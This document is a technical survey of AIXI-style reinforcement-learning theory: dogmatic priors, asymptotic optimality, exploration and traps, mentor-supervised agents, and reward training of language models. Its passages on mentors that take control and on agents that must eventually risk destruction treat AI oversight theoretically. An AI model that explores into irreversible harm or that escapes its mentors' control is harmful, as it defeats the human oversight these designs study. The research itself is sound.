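With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation leads to hell, and it values deviation at 0.0099 at most. If the diner has a dogmatic prior for the policy of always eating at the bistro, she thinks it 99% likely that after a single visit to the noodle bar she would never enjoy a meal again. Half of the bistro's meals are good, so she expects about 0.5 from eating there, fifty times the most she could expect from the noodle bar. She would try the noodle bar only if she came to expect fewer than about one good bistro meal in a hundred.

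Rothschild's patient seller gave up the better price only after a run of refusals, and more patience made this less likely. The diner gets stuck even without bad luck, and more patience does not help her, because the bound on the value of deviating is the same for every discount factor. As with the decoys in the earlier section on greedy agents, following the policy that $\nu$ recommends produces the results that $\nu$ predicts, but here the threat deters even an agent that counts the full value of information.

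The change of prior would have little effect on a forecaster. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the interpreter for running the original machine on the dogmatic one is seven bits long, and the forecaster's total loss from the switch is less than eight bits, however long the forecasting continues, whereas the diner's loss grows every Friday.

### Intelligence and optimality

Under a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI earns almost exactly what a given computable policy would earn, in every environment. With a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, rewards after round 459 carry less than 1% of the total weight. Only finitely many histories have that length, and the ordinary mixture predicts a positive reward after each, so $\varepsilon$ can be set below the lowest prediction. AIXI then follows the policy for all 459 rounds, and its value is within 0.01 of the policy's. This may require an $\varepsilon$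 far below 0.01, and therefore an interpreter longer than seven bits. For an agent with a finite lifetime, the same argument covers every policy, including uncomputable ones, because a finite table can list all the actions the policy will prescribe.

These results undermine a well-known definition of machine intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to score a policy by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

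$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi ,$$

where $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of environment $\nu$ and the values are those at the start, before any history. AIXI has the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the test. If it has a dogmatic prior instead, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest that any policy could get.

AIXI can also score badly if its own prior stays the same but the test weights environments by a different universal prior. AIXI's prior and tie-breaking rule determine its first action, so the test can put 99% of its weight on an environment that gives reward 0 forever after that action and reward 1 forever after any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. If the test uses yet another universal prior, a policy of doing nothing gets almost the top score.

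*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states AIXI's optimality in a way that is consistent with these theorems: no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior. But every Bayes-optimal agent is optimal under its own prior by definition, so this gives no reason to trust AIXI's prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

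Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal regardless of the machine, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property. Suppose the diner always eats at the bistro, and a rival policy first departs from this habit on the fifth Friday. Some computable environment reproduces the first four Fridays, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the diner goes to the bistro on the fifth and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment. The environment has to store only one short history and one action, so it is computable even for a policy that is not.

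### How the agent can escape

A dogmatic agent disobeys the dogma once its prospects are bad enough, and after a single deviation the dogma no longer affects its choices. If the diner visits the noodle bar and has a good meal, she has refuted $\nu$, under which every meal after a deviation is bad. If the meal is bad, then under $\nu$ she is now in hell whatever she does, so $\nu$ gives her no reason to prefer either restaurant, and only the ordinary environments affect her choice.

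Caring less about the future can lead AIXI to escape in this way. Suppose AIXI has to predict a long string of ones, earns 1 for each correct prediction, and has a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets only every third bit right. If it is patient, it follows the policy and earns 1/3 on average, less than the 1/2 it would earn by tossing a coin. If it cares only about the next reward, it soon learns that following the policy earns nothing on two bits out of three. On those bits, a 1% chance that there is no hell makes deviating worthwhile. Impatience would not make the diner leave her bistro, though, because she always values her next dinner there at about 0.5.

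Someone outside could try to make the agent give up the policy by withholding rewards. A commenter on the LessWrong post *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* doubts that this would always work. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a few accidental rewards, such as from a stray cosmic ray, could keep the agent's expectations above the threshold.

The trap also requires a lasting punishment. Leike and Hutter mention a class of environments in which Bayes-optimal agents learn to act optimally. In these environments, the agent can observe the full state and always recover from its mistakes, and its effective horizon must grow without limit. Hell is not in that class, so no prior over the class can give hell any weight. For most other classes of environments that react to the agent's actions, a suitable choice of weights produces a dogmatic prior for any Bayesian agent, not just AIXI. Leike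 also describes a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXI*tl*, a computable version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, from taking any action.

The essay *responses to all criticisms of aixi* defends AIXI's behaviour as sensible. It argues that a universal prior was never a state of pure ignorance, since the choice of machine encodes some knowledge, and that an agent which judges exploration too dangerous is right not to explore. Not exploring is correct given the agent's prior, but as with Rothschild's seller, the defence is only as good as that prior. The diner's 99% comes from how the machine was constructed, not from any knowledge she has about noodles.

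### Looking for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter designed these machines to keep AIXI from learning, and nobody would choose one by accident. Several commenters on the LessWrong post expected an ordinary programming language such as C++ to avoid the problem, but admitted they had no proof. This leaves open whether there is a principled way to tell a natural machine from a rigged one.

One proposal is to accept a machine only if it and some reference machine can imitate each other with short interpreters. This test would reject the indifference prior, which needs a key as long as the agent's life, but it is much less effective against the dogmatic prior. In one direction, the interpreter takes only seven bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. In the other, its length depends mainly on the complexity of the reference machine and on the policy, and a policy like "always go to the bistro" is very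 short. Leike and Hutter instead object that the test only moves the question to the choice of reference machine.

Markus Müller tried to remove the dependence on a reference machine in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. He let universal computers emulate one another at random, reasoning that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate and so should rarely come up. Stable long-run frequencies in this process would have provided natural weights for the computers. Müller proved that no such frequencies exist for the set of all computers, and suggested that every other attempt to remove the dependence must fail too. Restricting the process to some smaller set of computers can remove part of the dependence.

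Averaging over all universal machines does not rule out dogmatic priors either. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) studies a forecaster that spreads its initial weight over every universal machine and updates those weights as it sees data. Young proves that the priors obtainable this way are exactly the universal priors that single machines already provide. Someone free to choose the initial weights can therefore reproduce any universal prior, including a dogmatic one. Young concludes that a class of natural machines, if one exists, cannot allow arbitrary weights.

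Other authors settle for choosing the universal machine by convention. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) observes that choosing a universal machine means choosing a way of encoding other machines as strings of bits, and that it is easier to argue for a natural code than for a natural machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes agreeing on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option people converge on because they expect others to do the same. People could still write programs in their favourite languages by adding interpreters, which would keep the constants small in theorems about prediction. A convention rules out deliberately rigging an agent's machine, but no theorem shows that the agreed machine would give sensible weights to environments that look dangerous.

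### Teachers and mentors

A second commenter on the LessWrong post proposed changing the agent's data instead of its prior. In a "pure learning" phase, an operator would override the agent's controls and make it take many different actions, so that it sees what happens when it deviates. The commenter argued that with enough teaching all universal priors should lead to the same beliefs, but accepted that some priors are better than others because really perverse ones would take absurdly long. *responses to all criticisms of aixi* similarly suggests correcting the agent's misconceptions by supplying a suitable history of interactions as data.

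This works at once against the prior that Leike and Hutter constructed, since one forced visit to the noodle bar is enough. But a small change to the prior defeats it. Suppose the hell environment ignores everything in the first thousand rounds and punishes only deviations after that. If the teacher leaves after a thousand rounds, every lesson was as probable under this environment as under the ordinary mixture, so the agent considers the hell environment as likely as before.

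A critic in the discussion asked how the operator would know when the agent had explored enough. The critic imagined a prior that gives a large weight to a world just like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No teacher can correct that belief by demonstration. The critic also argued that an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced to, so a teaching phase is useful only for priors that are bad at first but reliably become good after a certain amount of teaching. Nobody had proposed such a prior. The commenter who had suggested the phase replied that even an agent with the right prior would need it, because limited computing power would make its initial beliefs differ from what that prior implies.

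Recent work replaces the teacher who leaves with mentors who stay but step in less and less often. In an early version, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), an agent that plans for the worst case can hand control to a mentor. Its expected reward comes to match or exceed the mentor's, while the probability of handing over control falls to zero. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, add a rate of learning and a simpler design. Their variant of AIXI deliberately uses the fear of loss that the dogmatic prior creates. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a large negative reward, $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new, so it keeps to what it knows.

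The mentors do the exploring. In round $t$, if no mentor is already in control, one takes over with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and stays for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ rounds, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A mentor also takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to $-1$ or below. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that over $T$ rounds, the number of rounds in which the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than under its best mentor grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. They also prove a safety result, that the agent itself never triggers an unprecedented event of a sufficiently simple kind.

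The mentors' share of control shrinks slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the random takeovers alone put a mentor in control about 70% of the time after a million rounds and about a quarter of the time after a billion. The agent's guarantee is also limited by how good its mentors are. A mentor who sometimes eats at the noodle bar would show the diner that no hell follows, but if all her mentors prefer the bistro, the theorem allows her to eat at the bistro forever.

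## Theorems on which agents eventually act optimally in every environment

Replacing a dogmatic prior with a better one does not guarantee that AIXI will learn to act optimally. Orseau had already proved in 2010 that for any fixed prior, there is a computable environment in which AIXI can settle for less reward than it could get. Other agents do learn to act optimally in every computable environment, but they must keep exploring forever, which is a serious problem if some mistakes are irreversible.

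### Three standards

An agent is asymptotically optimal over a class of environments if its expected future reward approaches the best attainable in each of them. In the notation of the last section, the gap after history $h_t$ is

$$G_t = V_\mu^{*}(h_t) - V_\mu^{\pi}(h_t),$$

where $V_\mu^{*}(h_t)$ is the value of the best policy for the true environment $\mu$, starting from $h_t$. Lattimore and Hutter define a strong and a weak version. Under strong asymptotic optimality, $G_t$ goes to zero with probability 1. Under the weak version, only the average of $G_1,\dots,G_t$ has to go to zero, so the agent may make serious mistakes forever if they take up a vanishing share of its time. Leike also considers optimality in mean, where the expected value of $G_t$ goes to zero. Serious mistakes may then continue forever if they become less and less probable.

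Suppose 70% of the noodle bar's meals and 50% of the bistro's are good, and the diner's discount factor is 0.9. She usually eats noodles but sometimes goes back to the bistro. If she is certain to go to the bistro tonight, the gap is at least $0.1\times0.2=0.02$.

| When she goes to the bistro | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Friday $t$ with probability $1/t$, decided that night | Yes | Yes | Yes |
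| The same, but each such visit commits her to another the next Friday | No | Yes | Yes |
| On Fridays 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | No | No | Yes |
| In blocks of Fridays, each twice as long as the last, choosing the bistro for all of block $k$ with probability $1/k$ | No | Yes | No |

The first policy meets all three standards even though she goes to the bistro infinitely often. The gap averages over coin tosses she has yet to make, so it is never more than $0.2/t$. Under the second policy, one bistro dinner makes the next one certain, and the gap returns to 0.02 infinitely often. Under the third, about half of her dinners so far will have been at the bistro each time a bistro block ends. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) use a policy like the third in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* to show that even logarithmic regret does not guarantee optimality in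 mean.

### Why AIXI stops testing

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of a Bayes-optimal agent that stops exploring. In the diner's terms, the bistro is worth 0.5 a night, and every noodle dinner is bad until a new cook arrives and good from then on. She gives probability 1/2 to the cook never coming and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to the cook starting on Friday $i$, counting from Friday 0. The noodle bar is worth trying on the first night. The cook has a 25% chance of already being there, and a bad dinner loses her only one night, so the visit is worth at least $0.25+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875$.

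If a visit on Friday $n$ fails, the probability that the cook will never come rises to $\frac{n+2}{n+3}$. In that case another visit is worth at most 0.45, and in every other case at most 1, so its value is at most

$$\frac{0.45(n+2)+1}{n+3}.$$

This is below 0.5 once $n$ is greater than 8. A failed visit on Friday 9 or later is therefore her last, and she makes at most ten visits in her life. If the cook arrives after her last visit, she never finds out.

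An agent with a different prior might keep testing for longer, but Orseau's proof shows that no prior over all computable environments keeps the agent testing in every one of them. Leike presents the proof in the form given in Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). The agent can stay at home for a reward of 1/2 per round, or set out on a trip that gives no reward until the agent returns. A trip that starts in round $t$ lasts until the rounds after it carry at most $1/t$ of the weight the agent gives to the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, a trip that starts in round 1,000 takes 66 rounds.

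Suppose AIXI makes infinitely many trips. When it sets out in round $t$, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$. Its predictions about its own policy converge to the truth, so just before a late enough trip it must expect almost nothing. But this environment is deterministic, so observations from it never contradict it, and its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w$. AIXI therefore always expects at least $w/2$ from staying at home. If $w$ is 1%, that is 0.005, whereas a trip that starts in round 1,000 is really worth at most 0.001. AIXI would therefore stay at home rather than make a late enough trip, which contradicts the assumption, so it makes only finitely many trips.

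Now take a second environment that is identical until AIXI's last trip is over, after which setting out gives a reward of 1 forever. AIXI has the same history in both environments, so it stays at home and loses 1/2 forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect. It requires no decoy or threat of hell, because AIXI stops exploring when it expects further tests to lose more reward than they gain.

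### What no agent can do

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any other agent could do better, and proved three limits. The limits are easiest to see with two actions: "up", which gives a reward of 1/2, and "down", which gives none.

The first limit is that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal over all computable environments if the discount function is computable. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next three rounds carry 27% of the total weight, so choosing down three times in a row is a substantial loss. A strongly optimal agent must therefore stop making such runs after some round $T$. But another environment is identical up to round $T$, and choosing down three times in a row after that gives a reward of 1 in every round from then on. Starting such a run there would be worth 0.73, but the agent never does and gets at most 0.5.

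No computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, because an environment can run the policy's program to predict each action and give a reward of 1 only if the agent takes a different one.

The third limit concerns far-sighted agents. If round $k$ has weight $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, then at any round $t$, half of the remaining weight lies more than $t$ rounds ahead. After a thousand rounds, an agent therefore has to explore for about a thousand more in a row to learn what matters to it. Exploring like this infinitely often keeps its average gap from falling to zero, so no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal.

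With geometric discounting, weak optimality is possible. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history were the true one. In round $t$, it also has probability $1/t$ of starting a burst of about $\ln t$ random actions. The bursts get longer so that they eventually cover any horizon. They take up only about a hundred of the first million rounds, so they hardly affect the average reward. But the theorem gives no rate of learning, and the agent may take an enormous time to find anything that requires a long plan, because ten random choices between two actions reproduce a given sequence with probability 1/1,024.

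### Exploring for information

BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced and Leike revised, adds bursts of exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent. The agent first finds the policy with the highest expected information gain over one effective horizon, measured by the KL divergence between its later and present beliefs. If this expected gain is above a threshold that falls slowly towards zero, the agent follows that policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it maximises expected reward, as AIXI does.

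The diner with a dogmatic prior shows how this avoids AIXI's failure. She is 99% sure that leaving the bistro leads to hell. A visit to the noodle bar would show her whether it does, so her expected information gain from going is about 0.08 bits. Eating at the bistro never changes her odds, so this expected gain stays the same. She goes once the threshold falls below it, because the calculation ignores her fear of hell.

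Exploration becomes rare because the agent can learn only a finite amount. If its prior has an entropy of 20 bits, it can expect to gain at most 20 bits over its life, so it can expect at most 200 bursts of exploration that each have an expected gain of 0.1 bits or more. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) had studied an agent that seeks only information in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. They proved that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which AIXI fails to do. BayesExp is weakly optimal in every countable class of environments, including random ones, provided that its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age.

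Optimism is another solution. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, use it to obtain asymptotically optimal agents for any finite or compact class of environments. Such classes are much smaller than the class of all computable environments.

### Committing to a hypothesis

Thompson sampling explores by acting on draws from the posterior, without measuring information. In the version that Leike and colleagues analyse, the agent acts on each draw for one effective horizon before drawing again. They prove that this agent is optimal in mean over any countable class that contains the true environment, with no condition on the discount function. They leave open whether it is also weakly optimal.

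Leike gives an informal explanation. Some environments the agent might draw predict higher rewards than it can get in the true one. When the agent acts on them, its rewards fall short, and those environments lose posterior weight. Other environments predict rewards that are too low. Acting on these may not reveal the error, because they may perfectly predict what happens under the policies they recommend. But the true environment's posterior probability does not fall to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it, or one with an equally good policy. The agent then gets higher rewards than the pessimistic environments predicted, and they lose weight too. A greedy agent never tests the pessimistic environments in this way.

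The agent has to stay with each draw for long enough. Suppose the agent gives a 10% chance to there being a treasure at the end of a road that takes ten rounds to walk and gives no reward along the way. If it keeps each draw for all ten rounds, it reaches the end on one attempt in ten. If it drew again every round, it would have to draw the treasure ten times in a row, which has a probability of one in ten billion. Leike shows that the problem is general, since two environments may differ only at the end of an effective horizon. An agent that does not explore for that long, infinitely often, cannot be asymptotically optimal in both.

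Commitment also prevents Thompson sampling from being strongly optimal. In an example that Leike and colleagues developed with Stuart Armstrong, the agent gets a reward of 1/2 each round by staying put, but may also take two steps along a path that could one day lead to a reward of 1. If the path never leads to that reward, the agent should turn back after the first step, but it has committed to the second step and takes it. With a discount factor of 0.9, this reduces value by 0.045, and it happens infinitely often. The diner's second policy has the same fault, because one visit to the bistro made the next one certain.

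### A strongly optimal agent

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) introduced an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, random or not, provided that its effective horizon stays bounded, as it does with geometric discounting.

This does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter, because Inq chooses actions at random. Their proof relies on a fixed round $T$ after which the agent makes no more long runs of downs, so that the treasure can be placed where only another such run would reach it. A random policy need not have such a round. If an agent chooses down with probability $t^{-1/3}$ in round $t$, both this probability and the gap in the original environment go to zero. But the probability of three downs in a row is about $1/t$. The sum of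 $1/t$ over all rounds is infinite, so the agent makes infinitely many such runs and eventually finds the treasure.

A fixed schedule like this is not enough in every environment. Suppose a door is open only in rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ expects to try the door only once in its whole life, and has a 29% chance of never trying it. A slower schedule would find this door but miss others that open even more rarely. Inq therefore ties its probability of exploring to what it expects to learn. In each round it considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, each designed to be as informative as possible, including those that it might have begun up to $m-1$ rounds ago. It takes the next step of each with probability

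$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\cdot\text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. Because it decides afresh at every step, it is never bound to a long and costly expedition, and its prospects stay close to the best attainable. The total probability of exploring goes to zero because the information in the prior is finite.

Inq explores slowly. For an expedition of ten steps, each step has a probability of at most 1 in 1,100, so the chance of completing it in this way is below one in $10^{30}$. Inq is also incomputable. Cohen and colleagues note that a small change to Lattimore and Hutter's argument rules out computable random policies as well. They tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal over all computable environments.

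### Small simulations

Versions of these agents with far fewer hypotheses run on ordinary computers. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) surveys AIXI and its relatives and tests them in gridworlds, small square maps that an agent crosses cell by cell. Cohen and colleagues used the same conventions to test Inq. One cell contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 on three visits out of four, and the agent had to find it. Each agent planned six moves ahead with a discount factor of 0.99, and the results were averages over 50 runs.

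On a 10-by-10 map, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling did about equally well. On a 20-by-20 map, Inq and BayesExp again did about equally well, but Thompson sampling did worse. Cohen and colleagues think this is because it often sampled a map with the dispenser more than six moves away. Its planner could not search that far ahead, so the agent wandered at random, while the other two always had an incentive to visit new cells. If so, Thompson sampling did worse because of the short planning horizon, which its theorem does not assume. The test was also easy for agents that seek new information, because exploring a grid well means little more than visiting new cells, and these maps contained nothing dangerous.

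### Traps

Irreversible mistakes make low regret impossible to guarantee. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, without knowing which is which. Whichever door it chooses, its regret grows in proportion to time in one of the two possible environments.

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with the best policy from its present position. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent stuck in a trap, where rewards stay low forever, therefore counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case it contains high rewards.

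Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a formal version of this warning. They assume there is no heaven, meaning that the agent's prospects do not approach the maximum value of 1. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose access to it. The event stays accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some computable plan of fixed length would cause it with at least some fixed probability.

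Suppose an agent keeps coming near a cliff but walks to the edge and jumps only five times in its life. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which a sixth jump brings the maximum reward forever. The agent behaves the same way in both environments, so in the second it misses this reward every time it comes near the cliff, and it is not strongly optimal. The same argument works for any finite number of jumps, so a strongly optimal agent that keeps coming near the cliff must jump infinitely often. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it survives 500 jumps with probability 0.7% and infinitely many with probability zero.

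The paper gives an example from one author's childhood, when he wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

If the agent is not destroyed, destruction must have become inaccessible to it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, though they acknowledge that the word does not fit every case. A chess program that cannot destroy itself, for example, has lost nothing. But an agent acting in the real world could use almost any useful ability to destroy itself, so losing every means of doing so would severely limit it. A safeguard such as a fence around a cliff would help only if the agent could never find a way past it.

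The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, which can escape destruction if opportunities for it become rare enough to take up a vanishing share of their time. But according to Cohen and colleagues, BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling all try everything, even in environments that contain a heaven.

### Safer goals and what they give up

An agent could settle for being Bayes-optimal. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable that AIXI may at some point decide that more exploration is not worth the risk. Settling for Bayes-optimality gives up any guarantee that holds for every prior, so a diner with a dogmatic prior would still stay at the bistro.

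Another option is to guarantee good results only where mistakes are reversible. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if an agent that behaves badly for a long time and then switches to the optimal policy loses less and less from the delay. They prove that any agent that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret in such an environment, under mild conditions on its discounting. Recoverability is a demanding assumption under geometric discounting, because the agent's horizon stays the same length and recovery must become faster over time. The guarantee also doesn't cover environments with traps. Parents similarly make a child's surroundings nearly safe to explore, so that her mistakes may injure her but not kill her. Cohen and colleagues note that by the time she leaves home, her beliefs must be good enough for her to recognise every danger that is too great to test.

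A mentor can explore on the agent's behalf, as in the designs described in the last section. Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, which hands control to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy. They prove that Mentee, like the pessimistic agent in that section, eventually does at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less, provided that its horizon is bounded. They tested it on 10-by-10 maps where each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps and collected more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself. The other learning agents had no mentor to show them where the traps were, so the test is better evidence for the value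 of a mentor than for Mentee's way of using one.

Mentee gives up the goal of acting optimally. It is also safe only when it is exploring and its mentor is safe. When it acts on its own beliefs, it can still enter a trap it has misjudged.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) keeps the more ambitious goal of low regret relative to the best policy, rather than the mentor's. The agent can ask an adviser to act for it, and takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the adviser take that action there. The adviser need not be good on average, but must always have some chance of choosing the best action. Suppose the diner's adviser eats noodles one Friday in ten and otherwise goes to the bistro, and so gets a good meal 52% of the time. Mentee's theorem guarantees the diner only 52% in the long run, whereas Kosoy's approach aims at the noodle bar's 70%. Kosoy's result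 is less general, because the regret bound covers only a finite list of environments, each with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. In an environment that never returns to the same state, such as a long conversation, the agent could not watch its adviser act in a state and later act in that state itself.

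## Theorems on language models trained by reward on their own samples

AIXI and its relatives choose actions by weighing explicit hypotheses about their environment. A language model has no explicit hypotheses, only numerical weights that determine the probability of each possible answer to a prompt. Training by reward adjusts these weights so that answers which scored well become more probable. In the bandit terms of the earlier sections, each prompt is a new situation and each possible text is an arm. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the model can never try more than a tiny fraction of its arms.

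### The training loop

At each step, the training program picks a prompt, such as a maths problem, and the model generates several answers, each drawn at random from its current probabilities. A verifier scores every answer, for example with 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if not. The program adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring answers more probable, and the updated model generates the next batch. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes two common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, in these terms.

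GRPO (group relative policy optimization) scores each answer in a group by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, it scores about +3.9 and each of the others scores −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect on the weights. If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are correct, every score is zero and the group has no effect. REINFORCE, an older algorithm, uses the raw rewards, and it also leaves the weights unchanged when every reward in a group is 0.

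How often the model succeeds therefore determines how often it learns anything. The middle columns of this table give the chance of at least one success, assuming the model does not change in the meantime.

| Probability of a correct answer | In one group of 16 | In 1,000 groups | Optimum with a penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | Almost 100% | 99.6% |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 80% | 69% |
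| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.00000001 | 0.000016% | 0.016% | 0.022% |

An ordinary training run can sample an answer whose probability is one in ten thousand, but an answer whose probability is one in a hundred million would appear only about once in six million groups. Tuyls and colleagues note that GRPO and PPO make no progress if the initial model almost never produces a rewarded answer.

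### The base model as a prior

The last column of the table concerns a different obstacle, which would remain even if the training program could score every possible text. Developers often penalise the model for drifting away from the base model, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If $p_0$ is the base model and $p$ the model in training, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0),$$

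where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best possible policy under this objective is

$$p^{*}(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes one line, because the objective can be rewritten as $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^{*})$, which is largest when $p$ equals $p^{*}$.

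This has the form of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ takes the place of the likelihood, and the optimum is the posterior. An answer to which the base model gives probability zero keeps probability zero whatever its reward, just as an agent whose misspecified prior excludes the truth can never learn it. A language model's probabilities come from exponentials and are never exactly zero, so in practice it matters how small they are. With rewards of 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the optimum multiplies the odds on a correct answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. This raises a probability of one in ten thousand to 69%, but one in a hundred million to only 0.022%. Weakening the penalty to $\beta=0.05$ would multiply the odds by almost 500 million.

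Korbak and colleagues also show that without any penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward, and the model loses its variety. The base model then has no effect on the optimum, but training still starts from it, so it affects which answers the model samples along the way.

### Why rare good answers gain slowly

The simplest mathematical model of this process gives every answer its own adjustable score $\theta(y)$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

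$$p(y)=\frac{e^{\theta(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\theta(y')}}.$$

When the learner samples an answer and receives a reward, that answer's score rises and all the other scores fall. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, write the average effect of one update on the score of $y$ as

$$\eta\,p(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $V$ is the average reward under the current probabilities. An answer gains if it is better than average. But it gains in proportion to its own probability, since the learner seldom samples a rare answer and so seldom has a reason to raise its score.

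Suppose there are two answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and every step uses the exact average update with $\eta=0.1$. If the good answer starts with probability 1%, it takes about 540 steps to reach 50%. If it starts at 0.01%, it takes about 50,000 steps, half of them just to reach 0.02%. Someone who stopped the run after 20,000 steps would see almost no improvement and might well conclude there was nothing to learn.

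Mei and colleagues prove more generally that in some problems the learner stays near its initial performance for a time inversely proportional to the best arm's starting probability. In their simulations with ten arms, the best arm started with a probability of 2% or 3%, and the learner came to favor it only after a long plateau.

### Updates that commit too early

One remedy is to divide each update by the probability of the sampled answer, which cancels the factor $p(y)$ on average. The natural policy gradient does this in the softmax case. With exact averages, the good answer's odds grow by the same factor at every step, and its probability rises from 0.01% to 50% in 92 steps instead of 50,000.

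The learner has only samples, though, and with samples the remedy can make it commit to a worse arm. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, prove this for two arms that always pay 1 and 0. Their learner first subtracts a fixed number $b$, called a baseline, from every reward. If $b$ is −1, the rewards count as 2 and 1, so whichever arm the learner takes becomes more probable. Suppose it takes the worse arm. It is then more likely to take that arm again, which raises the arm's probability further. The better arm's probability falls at least exponentially, so the chances of trying it in all the rounds to come add up to a finite number, and with positive probability the learner never does. If the better arm's starting log odds are $\theta_0\le 0$ and the step size is $\alpha$, then

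$$\Pr(\text{worse arm forever})\ \ge\ \big(1-e^{\theta_0}\big)\big(1-e^{\theta_0+\alpha b}\big)^{-1/(\alpha b)}.$$

This is 31% for a better arm that starts at 10%, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $b=-1$. Chung and colleagues also ran 100 simulations at each of three step sizes. The learner got stuck on the worse arm in 5, 14 and 22 of the 100 runs, with the highest count at the largest step size.

The baseline matters because it determines whether a mediocre reward makes the arm that produced it more or less likely to be chosen again. In another of their examples, three arms give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The baseline that makes the updates least noisy, which is the one usually recommended, can lie below 0.7, and the learner may then commit to the second arm. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best arm with probability 1, even though the updates are noisier. *The Role of Baselines in Policy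 Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the current average reward $V$ can also guarantee that the natural gradient reaches the best arm. GRPO's group average is an estimate of $V$, so its baseline is of a fairly safe kind, although these theorems do not cover GRPO itself.

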